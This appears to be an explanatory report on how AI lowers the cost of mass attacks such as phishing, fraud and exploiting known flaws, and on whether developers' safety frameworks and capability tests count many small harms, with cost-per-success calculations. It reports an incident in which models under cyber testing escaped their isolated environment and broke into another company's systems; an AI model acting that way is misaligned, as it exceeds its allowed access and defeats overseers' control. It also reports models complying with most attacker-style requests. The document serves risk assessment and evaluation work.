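# Assessing the harm from cheap, numerous AI-enabled attacks

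## Cheap attacks in large numbers, and how AI models are tested for danger

Phishing, fraud, hoax emergency calls, harassment and break-ins through known software flaws all existed long before language models, the AI systems that produce text and computer code on request. The models mainly reduce the work each attack takes. A criminal who once wrote each message by hand can have a model write thousands, hold many conversations at once and drop the people who don't answer. The total harm can be large even if no single attack is new or especially damaging. AI developers and governments, however, have mostly tested whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe.

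Five kinds of attack are easy to repeat cheaply. Phishing is a message that impersonates a trusted sender to obtain a password, a payment or a click; spear phishing is tailored to one recipient. Fraud covers deception for money more broadly, from fake investments to a cloned voice of a relative in trouble. Swatting is a false emergency report that sends armed police to someone's address, and hoax threats, such as bomb threats against schools, force evacuations and tie up responders. Harassment is repeated abuse of a person, sometimes with fabricated sexual images. Exploiting known software flaws means breaking into a system through a publicly known weakness, often one whose fix the owner has not installed.

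It is hard to establish how common the AI-assisted versions are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that more than 100 experts helped guide, found many documented cases of AI-generated content in scams, blackmail and harassment but little systematic data on their frequency or severity. Victims often keep quiet out of embarrassment or fear of further harm.

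### Three ways AI adds harm

AI can make possible an attack that nobody could carry out before, or enable people to carry out a known attack they previously lacked the skill for. It can also lead to cheap attacks in large numbers by making a known attack less expensive, so that attackers carry it out far more often.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) was an early statement of the idea. Its authors distinguished new threats from the expansion of existing ones, and expected expansion to take three forms: more people would be able to afford an attack, attacks would be more frequent, and more targets would be worth attacking. They reasoned that AI systems can be efficient, meaning they do a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and scalable, meaning more computing power or more copies let them do it many more times. Their main example was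 spear phishing, in which messages are tailored to the victim. Generic phishing is profitable despite very low success rates because attackers send so much of it, while spear phishing works better but takes skilled labour. Attackers therefore had to trade scale against effectiveness, and automating the research and writing makes that trade-off less severe.

Later classifications make similar divisions, usually using the word "uplift" for what an attacker can do with the model beyond what their existing tools allowed. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind study by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), distinguishes capability uplift (more people able to launch sophisticated attacks), throughput uplift (greater scale and speed) and new risks from autonomous systems. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance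 from the US standards agency NIST, lists automation, accessibility and attainment (a better chance that an attack succeeds). Attainment fits the threefold division badly, because a more convincing scam can succeed more often without any change in who sends it or how many they send. When assessing cheap attacks, it belongs with cost, because a higher success rate spreads the same spending over more victims.

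Wider access and lower cost also overlap in practice. Crimeware-as-a-service, the sale or rental of ready-made criminal tools and infrastructure, brings in newcomers and saves experienced criminals time. Bengio and colleagues report that underground markets now sell pre-packaged AI tools of this kind. Open-weight models have a similar double effect because anyone can download their parameters and run a private copy, and the developer cannot cut off a user who does.

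People who police abuse on online platforms mostly describe the change as an increase in volume. In *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026), one participant said moderators can't keep up because producing harmful content is "so much easier, faster, cheaper". This is testimony about workload, though, and doesn't include a count of attacks or victims.

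Making one step of an attack cheaper raises the number of attacks only if that step was limiting it, which is a serious objection to inferring more attacks from cheaper ones. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) examines whether phishing surged after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, as one might expect. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reports in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group's count rose gradually until March 2023 and then fell sharply, which the group attributed to the closure of a free domain name provider. Lukošiūtė and Swanda inferred that writing the emails was probably never what limited phishing, though they allowed that criminals might simply be slow to adopt the tools. Their figures are poor evidence about present volumes because they come from the first period of public chatbots, when models were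 far weaker than those of 2026, but the objection does not depend on the date.

### From threat model to test

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, usually scored by the share of tasks it completes. In cybersecurity, the most common form is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model solves a security puzzle to find a hidden piece of text, often by breaking into a practice system. Other evaluations test the model's knowledge with questions, compare people's work with and without its help, or place it in a simulated network. Companies and governments rely partly on these results when they decide whether to release a model.

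Evaluators choose the tasks using a threat model, which describes who might attack, by what steps, against whom and with what result. NIST advises developers to identify the attacker, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, how the model is relevant to each task, and the resulting harm. It also suggests looking for bottlenecks, the steps that currently hold an attacker back. A model that can do a step attackers already find easy adds little to the risk.

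Rodriguez and colleagues analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and identified seven typical attack chains, including phishing. They used incident records and expert interviews to find the stages that required the most time, effort and knowledge from attackers, then selected 50 challenges that tested the skills needed at those stages. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that later systems have long overtaken, solved 11: six of the ten easiest, four of the 28 at medium difficulty and one of the 12 hard ones.

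The team concluded that AI at that time mainly added speed and scale to attackers' work and did not give them breakthrough abilities. Their framework lists measures suited to testing this conclusion about volume, including the time a task takes and the model's ability to repeat it across many targets. But their results for Gemini include only the share of challenges solved and the potential cost savings inferred from it.

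One good reason evaluators look for the hardest task a model can do is that company safety policies direct them to. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a nonprofit evaluator's comparison of twelve companies' policies, found that nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and need stronger safeguards. The threat models behind these thresholds most often concern biological weapons, cyberattacks (on critical infrastructure, for example) and the automation of AI research. If a policy also has a severity threshold, meaning its strictest rules apply only above a certain level of harm, many small frauds can escape those rules.

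The other reason is that a model can fail a task either because it lacks the ability or because the evaluators did not find a way to bring it out. The worst behaviour that testers observe is therefore a lower bound on the worst the model could do, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out. To raise that bound, evaluators give the model tools, refine their prompts, train it further, or test a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. NIST also tells evaluators to allow for attackers who can put in more effort than they did.

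Events have justified the concern with peak ability. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from a Washington think tank, describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models being tested for cyber skills escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

Peak-capability assessment means judging a model's danger by the hardest harmful task it can complete. It suits catastrophes, where one success may be enough to cause the harm and the main uncertainty is whether the model can succeed at all. It is much less suited to fraud, because models have been able to write convincing messages for years and the harm now depends on how many messages criminals send, what they pay for them and who receives them.

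### One large attack and 400,000 small ones

Take two uses of the same AI model, with invented figures. In one, an attacker breaks into a company's network and does $100 million of damage. In the other, fraudsters deceive 400,000 people over a year and take $500 from each:

400,000 × $500 = $200 million

The frauds do twice the damage of the intrusion. A test of the hardest task can detect the danger of the intrusion, because a model that used to fail at it now succeeds. The same test gives no information about the frauds, because each needs only an easy task that earlier models could also do. Scores on the easy task were near the maximum before the frauds multiplied and stayed there afterwards. A reviewer who looked at the frauds one by one would also find none that seemed serious enough for special rules.

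The comparison so far assumes that both harms are certain and that the model causes all of them. Suppose instead that the intrusion has a one in ten chance of happening in a given year, so its expected damage is $10 million a year. Suppose also that 300,000 of the frauds would have happened without the model, so the model adds only the remaining 100,000, or $50 million. The frauds still do five times as much expected harm, but that depends on the assumptions. If the intrusion were certain, its $100 million would be twice the harm that the model added through fraud.

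The $200 million is the aggregate harm, which is the total harm from all attacks of one kind over a period. To assess the AI model, an assessor needs the difference between aggregate harm with the model and without it. The test for the intrusion is still the right way to find that danger.

### The quantities an assessor needs

Multiplying victims by losses gives the size of the harm, but explaining why there were 400,000 victims, and whether a cheaper model would lead to more, takes six quantities. The table lists them in the order they are measured and extends the invented fraud example, which now assumes that 200 operators make 40 million attempts in the year at 50 cents each.

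| Quantity | Meaning | In the invented fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost per success | The total cost of all attempts, failed ones included, divided by the number of successes | $20 million ÷ 400,000 = $50 |
| Throughput | The number of attacks an operator can complete in a given time | 200,000 attempts a year |
| Attempt success rate | The share of individual attempts that achieve the attacker's aim | 400,000 ÷ 40 million = 1% |
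| Break-even point | The value or number of victims at which an attack's expected return equals its cost | $50 taken from each victim |
| Victim pool | The people or systems an attack can reach and that could fall to it | 2 million people |
| Loss per victim | The harm to each person or organisation that falls to the attack | $500 |

Suppose that before the model existed, each attempt took $5 of human labour. At a success rate of 1%, each success cost $500, exactly what it brought in, so nobody had a reason to run the fraud. With the model, each attempt costs 50 cents, so a success costs $50 and leaves a profit of $450. The success rate is still 1%, so an evaluation that scored the model only by how often its messages worked would show no difference between a fraud not worth running and one with 400,000 victims.

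The break-even point has fallen from $500 to $50, so it is now profitable to deceive people with much less money to lose. NIST recognises that automation could similarly make it worthwhile to launch cyberattacks on targets that now yield too little to justify using expert human operators.

The volume of attacks depends on how many an operator can run at once, as well as on cost. An operator who makes 200,000 attempts a year averages about 550 a day, too many for one person to conduct as separate conversations. Parallelism, or running many attacks at the same time, removes that limit. Lukošiūtė and Swanda list it among the main reasons for attackers to adopt an AI tool, along with lower cost, ease of use and a better chance of getting past defences.

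The pool of potential victims limits how far the fraud can grow. If nobody falls for it twice and no new people enter the pool, 400,000 victims a year would exhaust a pool of 2 million in five years. The success rate would probably drop well before then, because the easiest victims would go first. An assessor who projects the first year's growth forward without accounting for this limit will overstate the harm.

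Loss per victim is easiest to measure for fraud, where the victim loses roughly what the attacker gains. In swatting and harassment, the attacker often gains no money, while the victim suffers fear or injury and the public pays for the police response. For these attacks, dollar figures capture only part of the harm, and a monetary break-even point has little meaning.

For cyberattacks, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, have tried to put numbers on a similar chain. They estimate yearly damage from four factors:

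expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

They applied this to nine attack scenarios, with and without AI, using estimates from human experts for one scenario and from language models role-playing experts for the rest. In seven of the nine, the AI available at the time raised the expected damage. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios, and AI affected both the number of attacks and their quality. The team advises against using its exact figures for decisions, and the spread in the human estimates shows why. Nine cybersecurity specialists differed far more over the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than over the probability of success. Estimates of a probability stay closer together because it cannot exceed 1, but guesses about how many more people will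 attack, or how often, have no similar limit.

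## Checking whether a safety framework counts many small harms

AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out which dangers they test for and what they will do if a model proves dangerous. A framework can fail to count many small frauds for several reasons. Its definition of serious harm may refer to a single event, its conditions for tracking a risk may exclude harm that builds up slowly, or its tests may cover only difficult tasks. One clause may also mention scale while another excludes gradual harm, so an assessor has to read the clauses together.

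### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) is the company's policy on "severe harm" from its models. OpenAI defines this as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks three areas closely: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches the High threshold in one of these areas needs effective safeguards before release. A model that reaches the next threshold, Critical, also needs them during development.

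OpenAI tracks a risk in this way only if it meets five criteria. The table applies them to automated fraud.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Automated fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the AI capability to severe harm | Passes, if many losses can add up to severe harm |
| Measurable | Tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm | Passes, if the tests cover cost and volume as well as skill |
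| Severe | A plausible threat model that ends in severe harm | Arguable |
| Net new | An outcome nobody could achieve with the tools of 2021 | Passes, if AI makes fraud much cheaper or larger |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Severe harm that people feel at once, or that no feasible measure can remedy | Fails on the ordinary reading |

The "net new" criterion is easier to meet than it sounds. OpenAI counts an outcome as new if nobody could previously have achieved it "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost", so even an old crime like fraud can qualify. The invented fraud would qualify on cost, because it is not worth running at $5 an attempt but is very profitable at 50 cents. The fixed 2021 baseline also makes the criterion easier to meet. If OpenAI compared each model only with the one before, a long series of small price cuts might never count as a new risk.

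Whether this harm can be measured depends mostly on choosing the right test. A test that records what each successful deception costs would track the harm better than a score for how convincing a model's messages are. Such tests are feasible, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has already tested models on fraud.

Severity is harder to judge because OpenAI gives a sum of money without a time period. It also doesn't say whether an assessor may add up the losses from separate crimes, or whether to count crimes committed with one model or with all of them. The hypothetical fraud took $200 million in a year, so a thousand frauds of that size would be needed to reach $200 billion. If the figure applies to a single event, no ordinary consumer fraud could come near it. If it applies to a year's total, fraud qualifies only when AI adds hundreds of billions of dollars to annual losses.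 With no time limit, an extra $20 billion a year would be enough after ten years.

The last criterion is the hardest for fraud to meet. Each victim may feel the loss at once, but the severe harm is the total, which builds up over months. In the meantime, banks can block payments, online platforms can close accounts, and OpenAI can ban users. Money sent abroad is often gone for good, and nobody can recall an open-weight model after criminals have downloaded it, but banks and police may still have feasible ways to reduce next month's losses.

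The severity and timing criteria are also hard to meet together. Adding up losses over a longer period makes it easier to reach hundreds of billions of dollars but harder to call the result instantaneous. A wave of fraud could meet both only if it did enormous damage very quickly or if nobody could slow it. Together, the two criteria exclude almost any harm made up of small crimes, however large the total.

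A risk has to meet all five criteria. This is one of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's objections in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, where he writes that the policy covers only "specific named and measurable things that might go wrong". OpenAI has a second list, Research Categories, for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. It had five entries in April 2025, and none covers fraud as such, though one of them, long-range autonomy, includes deceiving people where an autonomous attack requires it.

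### Scale in OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold

OpenAI includes volume in its rules for cyberattacks. A model reaches the High threshold if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. The danger OpenAI describes at this level is that a larger volume of existing kinds of attack could upset the balance between attackers and defenders. This is strong evidence against the claim that severity-based frameworks ignore volume altogether.

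The clause covers some cheap attacks much better than others. Automated break-ins through known software flaws fit it well, provided the targets have reasonable defences. Fake investment schemes, hoax bomb threats and harassment campaigns need not involve breaking into any computer, so an assessor would have to read "cyber operations" very broadly to include them.

There is also no further threshold for volume once a model has reached High. By August 2026 OpenAI had already rated earlier models High, including GPT-5.6 Sol, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The Critical threshold concerns much harder tasks, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Astra was the first model to reach it, as OpenAI announced in September in *Path to Astra*. Suppose two successive models are both rated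 High, and the second can carry out the same attacks at a tenth of the cost. Attackers could then afford ten times as many attacks, yet the second model would cross no new threshold. The safeguards for High would still apply, but the rating would not show that those safeguards had more attacks to stop.

### Meta's fraud outcome

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, uses criteria similar to OpenAI's but produces a different result. It covers risks that are plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI credits an earlier version of the framework with influencing its own criteria. Meta describes a catastrophic outcome as large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible, without giving a number. It says that harms which unfold gradually or can be partly remedied may not meet the criteria, and that it handles such harms through other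 safety processes.

Meta's list of catastrophic outcomes includes fraud, although those clauses alone suggest it would be left out. The outcome, called Cyber 3, is large-scale casualties or significant financial loss through "scaled long form fraud, extortion, and scams". In the matching threat scenario, criminals automate choosing victims, writing to them, running accounts and moving money, at much lower cost or in much less time than without advanced AI. One example capability is managing tens of thousands of realistic accounts with very little human involvement, which is about volume and doesn't require any single step to be difficult.

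Meta does not explain how Cyber 3 meets the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion. It may regard the victims' money as unrecoverable, or it may have decided that fraud on this scale was too important to leave out. The same phrase appears in two frameworks, but only one lists fraud, so a company's criteria are a poor guide to what it will test unless they are read alongside its list of outcomes.

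The wording has changed between versions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, records the text in force in January 2026 in its report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). That text described "widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations" from scaled fraud and scams. Version 2 adds extortion and refers instead to "significant financial loss". This no longer implies many victims, as "widespread" did, so it is unclear whether the loss is one victim's or everyone's combined.

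#### How Meta says it would test for it

Meta uses a test with a numerical threshold for its other two cyber outcomes, which concern network intrusions and unknown software flaws. The model first attempts simple security puzzles. If it scores below 75% in every category, Meta rates its risk as moderate or lower. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta gives it a provisional rating of high and holds back deployment until it has completed harder tests. Taking over a realistic company-sized network without setting off any standard alarm, for example, would confirm the high rating.

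For Cyber 3, Meta has only a plan for designing the tests. It says that internal and external experts will study current fraud, identify the largest bottlenecks that AI could remove, build an evaluation for each relevant capability and set the score that would mean high risk. It doesn't name any particular test, score or sum of money. Starting from bottlenecks is sensible, but until Meta sets the scores, outsiders can't tell what result would delay a release. The preparedness report that Meta promises to publish with each frontier model should describe the evaluations and their results.

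Meta could not simply reuse the scoring method from its hacking tests. The 75% figure is a "pass@10" score, meaning the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then:

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

A model that succeeds on 13% of attempts scores about 75%, and one that succeeds on 90% scores almost 100%. Although these scores are fairly close, the weaker model's expected cost per success is about seven times the stronger model's if every attempt costs the same. Someone attacking a single valuable network may not care about a few extra attempts, but for a fraudster making millions of them, the added cost can determine whether the scheme makes money.

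### Thresholds at other companies

The safety frameworks of the other Frontier Model Forum members differ in how far they count many small harms. The table uses the cyber thresholds that the Forum recorded as of January 2026, and an assessor should check them against any later versions.

| Developer | Cyber threshold | Does it reach many small attacks? |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with "high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Possibly, if each attack counts as high-impact |
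| Anthropic | Significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks | Automation counts, but simple fraud does not |
| Amazon | Helping a moderately skilled attacker find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | Only through newly discovered flaws |
| Microsoft | Four levels, of which Medium includes helping low-skilled people with phishing and High requires very disruptive or destructive attacks | Phishing counts, but only at Medium |

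Google DeepMind's wording best allows an assessor to calculate total harm by adding up the expected harm from many attacks. However, the words "high impact" limit which attacks count, and a $500 fraud probably wouldn't qualify. Microsoft is the only one of the four whose threshold names phishing. An assessor would still need to check what Microsoft must do when a model reaches Medium, because the level has no practical effect if it triggers no safeguards.

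The Frontier Model Forum found two thresholds that are common across the industry. One is giving non-experts significant help with sophisticated attacks, and the other is carrying out whole attacks without human involvement. Automation is a concern partly because an autonomous system could attack many targets at once without a break. But the forum lists as an open question how to treat "cumulative" help, which makes a population of novice attackers slightly more dangerous, compared with help that lets one attacker carry out a very large attack. Whether a framework counts small harms depends heavily on the answer, and the companies had not agreed on one.

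The forum's advice on method emphasises large single attacks. The forum describes threat modelling as typically starting from the most severe outcomes, and its historical examples include NotPetya, destructive malware that spread around the world in 2017. It also suggests five tasks that could indicate dangerous ability: planning attacks, finding unknown flaws, writing complex malware, gaining deeper access to a system and attacking a well-defended target autonomously. All but the first are technically demanding. A company could test its model on all five and still not know how the model would affect the price of a phishing campaign.

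### "A single incident" in OpenAI's legal framework

OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), with a threshold far below hundreds of billions of dollars but a stricter way of counting. Published in May to explain how OpenAI meets new legal requirements, it covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage or losses "arising from a single incident". Five separate frauds of $200 million each would total $1 billion, but no single incident would reach that sum. A prosecutor might treat thousands of thefts by one gang as a single scheme, and an assessor could argue that such a scheme is a single incident. The document doesn't settle the point. OpenAI introduces these figures with the word "including", so they may not be its whole definition of severe harm.

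The document addresses two sets of rules, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The single-incident wording is OpenAI's own summary, written to cover both, so it is weak evidence of how the Code treats many small incidents. An assessor who needs to know should check the Code itself.

Scale also appears in the document's middle level for cyberattacks, where one example is the ability to "automate and scale the volume of existing cyberattacks". OpenAI's examples of harmful manipulation, another category that might cover scams, are political, such as election interference. The company considers monitoring after release a better response to many of these risks than testing beforehand.

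### OpenAI's announced rewrite

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may not remain in force for long. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise the framework. By then its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing, and early results suggested that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that most of the existing document dated from 2023, and that models were now approaching or reaching the critical thresholds it described.

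The changes OpenAI described in August concern what a model might do during training and testing. They include stronger isolation from the internet, closer monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions, and more work to make it behave as intended. The company said it wanted the framework to bring these safeguards together and better reflect the abilities of future models. It announced no change to the definition of severe harm or to the five criteria, so the August plan would not bring fraud into the framework.

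OpenAI rated Astra under its existing Preparedness Framework on September 1. Late that month, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework" for safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence about the risk of a training run. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI has published a rewritten Preparedness Framework. For any model released since then, an assessor should check which version the company cites in its system card, the safety report that accompanies a release.

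### The argument that severity thresholds overlook volume

The case against these thresholds has three steps, each open to challenge. The first is that many small harms can add up to as much as one catastrophe. The second is that AI can increase that total by making attacks cheaper, even if it can't do anything harder than before. The third is that if a framework covers only very severe outcomes or very difficult tasks, and no other process addresses the total, a company can release a model that adds a great deal of harm without crossing any threshold.

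Small harms can add up, but whether AI-enabled fraud does enough harm in total to rival a catastrophe is an empirical question. OpenAI's standard for severe harm, hundreds of billions of dollars, is very high. To show that the framework has missed a severe harm, an assessor needs to estimate the losses that AI adds.

The claim that AI can make attacks cheaper is fairly secure. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, starts from the premise that AI is changing the "speed, scale, and economics of cybersecurity". It is less certain that cheaper attacks lead to more attacks, since phishing reports did not clearly surge after ChatGPT appeared.

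Lukošiūtė and Swanda provide the main support for the claim that capability evaluations miss part of the risk. They say a risk assessment has to identify a hazard, then estimate how often it will occur and what its consequences will be. Someone who builds a capability evaluation has already chosen a hazard. The score helps estimate frequency, because attackers are more likely to use a model that works reliably, but it doesn't show whether they would find the model worth adopting or how much damage they would do with it.

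Lukošiūtė and Swanda tried this approach on AI assistants that answer attackers' technical questions. They wrote 100 requests in neutral language, as a real attacker might, and gave them to OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models complied with at least 90% of the requests, and their accuracy ranged from 33% to 55%. Despite the high compliance, Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk to be only moderate, because the help did not reduce costs much, allow attacks on a much larger scale or enable complete novices to carry out whole attacks. Models have improved greatly since then, so the rating is out of date.

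Their result complicates the case against severity thresholds, because considering frequency and consequences made the risk look smaller than the test scores suggested. Critics of the thresholds expect it to make fraud look larger. An assessor who leaves out volume can therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also respond to the argument that testing many capabilities gives early warning, since nobody can reliably predict which ones criminals will adopt. They accept that any risk assessment will miss things, but reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. They recommend adding economic measures to the tests, which would make the early warning more useful for cheap attacks.

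The criticism that safety frameworks respond only to severe outcomes and hard tasks is only partly true. OpenAI's High cyber threshold is about scaling attacks, and Meta lists fraud by name. The criticism is fair for fraud under OpenAI's policy, and for harassment and hoax threats under both companies' policies. It is much weaker for automated break-ins.

Developers also defend the high bar as a deliberate choice. OpenAI says it wants the most severe risks to receive "attention commensurate with their magnitude", and that its other safety measures deal with many lesser harms. This makes practical sense, because almost any modern model can write a scam message. A threshold at that level would apply to every release and would not help a company decide which ones need exceptional care. But if magnitude is the standard, $300 billion in losses should count the same whether it comes from one attack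 or from 600 million frauds of $500 each.

The better defence is that a company may get no second chance after a catastrophe, but would have time to notice and respond to fraud that grows over months. That justifies relying less on tests before release for fraud, as long as someone is watching for its growth and has the power to stop it.

Usage policies and monitoring are supposed to do that job. Their advantage over pre-release tests is that they can directly reduce the number of attacks. Meta, for example, lists strict rate limits, identity checks and abuse monitoring among the protections it would evaluate for a model with dangerous cyber abilities. But each company sees only the activity on its own service. Criminals who divide their work among several providers will look like smaller operations to each one, and the developer of an open-weight model can't see what criminals do with it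 on their own computers.

Monitoring may also commit a company to less than a framework does. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI has promised not to release a model that reaches the High threshold until its safeguards are sufficient. A company that handles fraud through a separate process should be able to say what level of fraud would make it restrict a model, and who would check. If it can't, an assessor can place very little weight on the framework's assurance that lesser harms are handled elsewhere.

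## Measuring the cost of one successful attack

An attacker who can retry cheaply can succeed with a model that usually fails. Evaluators can account for this by measuring the expected cost per success, which is the total spent divided by the number of successes. *When Success Rates Mislead*, a December 2025 article from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, recommends reporting this figure alongside the success rate. At $1 per run, a model that succeeds only 1% of the time costs about $100 per success, which many criminals can afford.

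### Deriving the cost from the success rate

Suppose each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*. Let *N* be the expected number of attempts needed for one success. The attacker has to make at least one attempt. With probability 1 − *p* it fails, and the attacker is back at the start with *N* more attempts to expect:

*N* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*N*

Solving this gives *N* = 1/*p*, so the expected cost per success is *c*/*p*. For the invented fraud, that is $0.50 ÷ 0.01 = $50, as before. If attempts vary in cost, *c* is the average cost.

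A single attacker can do much better or worse than the average. When *p* is small, someone who spends *c*/*p* has about a 63% chance of at least one success, and would have to spend about three times as much for a 95% chance. Luck matters a lot to someone with a small budget, but it evens out over thousands of attempts.

### Irregular's two results

Irregular applied the formula to one leading model's results on two of its own hacking challenges.

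| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost of a run | Average cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting misused cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a publicly known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Successful runs cost less than average because the model stops when it reaches the goal, while failing runs often continue to the evaluators' step limit. That limit was 100 steps in the cryptography challenge and 1,000 in the network challenge, which partly explains why failures cost so much more in the network challenge. The averages imply that a failed run there cost about $42, nearly six times as much as a successful one. There were about 23 failures for every success, so failures accounted for almost all of the $965.

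The price of a successful run can be a very poor guide to what an attacker would pay, because the attacker also pays for failed runs. Slashdot quotes the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) as reporting that GPT-5.5 solved one especially difficult challenge for $1.73. That figure covers one successful run, and calculating the cost per success would also require the number of failures. *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (David and Gervais, 2025) gives an average of $3.67 for each open-source project its system assessed, whether or not the system found a serious flaw. In *Failure got cheap*, the blogger lucavauda describes 1,000 attempts that cost just under $20,000 in total and found a bug that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. If that was the only useful find, the cost per success was close to $20,000, although each attempt cost only about $20.

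Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a challenge as practically solved when a success costs a manageable amount. Whether $965 is manageable depends on what the attacker stands to gain. A gang that extorts companies could easily pay that much, but the sum is nearly twice what the hypothetical fraud takes from each victim.

The two figures are also less precise than they look. Irregular does not give the number of runs, but one success in 24 would produce a rate of about 4.16%. If that was the count, the 95% confidence interval for the cost per success would run from about $190 to $38,000. For this reason, the security firm TrustedSec used 100 attempts per challenge when it tested six models in *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security*. With only ten attempts, getting three successes instead of one would cut the estimated cost per success to a third.

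### When failures are linked or have consequences

The formula *c*/*p* assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success whatever happened before, and that a failure costs nothing beyond the attempt.

The first assumption is wrong when repeated attempts fail for the same reason. Suppose an attacker has 100 targets, of which 90 are immune, attempts on the other ten succeed 10% of the time, and each attempt costs $1. One attempt at every target costs $100 and yields one success on average, as expected from a 1% success rate. With up to ten attempts at each target, the cost per success rises to about $148. With up to 100, it reaches about $910, because most of the money is spent on immune targets. An average success rate across many targets therefore understates the cost per success of repeatedly attacking the same targets. Conversely, attackers who learn from each failure will pay less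 than tests that start every run afresh would suggest.

The second assumption breaks down when a target notices a failed attempt. Suppose each failure has probability *d* of alerting the target, which then closes off the attack for good. The chance that the attacker ever gets in is:

*p* ÷ [*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*]

At Irregular's 1.7% success rate and a 10% chance of detection per attempt, an attacker has about a 15% chance of succeeding before being detected, however much they are willing to spend. A cost of $224 per success would be badly misleading for an attacker who wants one particular target.

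An attacker who is happy with any similar target can simply move on to the next one, and the expected cost stays at *c*/*p*. It rises only if getting caught is itself expensive. If each detection costs the attacker *L* in lost accounts or equipment, the formula becomes:

expected cost per success = [*c* + (1 − *p*)*dL*] ÷ *p*

If *L* is $50 and the other figures stay the same, the cost per success rises from $224 to about $513. Fast detection can therefore make mass attacks more expensive, mainly by destroying things the attacker has to replace.

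Irregular recommends its metric for attackers with limited resources who target many systems and face few consequences for failing. It considers the chance of success within a few attempts more important for a state-backed group pursuing one sensitive network. Mass fraud and automated break-ins mostly fit the first case, so the metric suits them well.

### When every attempt fails

If a model never succeeds, dividing the total cost by the number of successes is impossible, but the test still sets a lower limit on the cost. Suppose 100 runs at $4 each all fail. The largest success rate reasonably consistent with this is the one at which 100 failures in a row would still happen 5% of the time:

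(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3%

At a 3% success rate, each success would cost $4 ÷ 0.03, or about $133. After spending $400, the evaluators can conclude only that a success probably costs more than $133.

For any reasonably large number of failed runs, this lower limit is about a third of the money spent. Irregular contrasts a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 with one that evaluators abandoned after $2. By this rule, the $10,000 test shows that a success costs more than about $3,300, while the $2 test rules out very little. To show that a success costs more than $10,000, evaluators have to spend about $30,000 without one.

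Irregular treats zero successes as a likely sign that the model lacks the capability, though it notes that evaluators could calculate a confidence interval. Zero successes are weak evidence unless there are many runs. Irregular's own cryptography challenge had a 1.7% success rate. At that rate, 100 runs would all fail about 18% of the time, and evaluators would then record a $224 attack as impossible.

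### Two studies that put prices on attacks

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2025) tested eight AI agents on 25 real software systems with 40 known flaws. Companies had paid outside researchers rewards of $10 to $30,485 for reporting these flaws. In separate tasks, the agents had to find a flaw without being told where it was, exploit a flaw given a full description, and fix a flaw. They had up to three attempts at each task.

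The best agent at finding flaws, OpenAI's Codex with the o3 model, found 12.5% of them, worth $3,720 in rewards. Running the model cost $123, or about $25 per flaw found. Codex with the smaller o4-mini model fixed 90% of the flaws, worth $14,422 in rewards, for $21 in total, or about 58 cents per fix.

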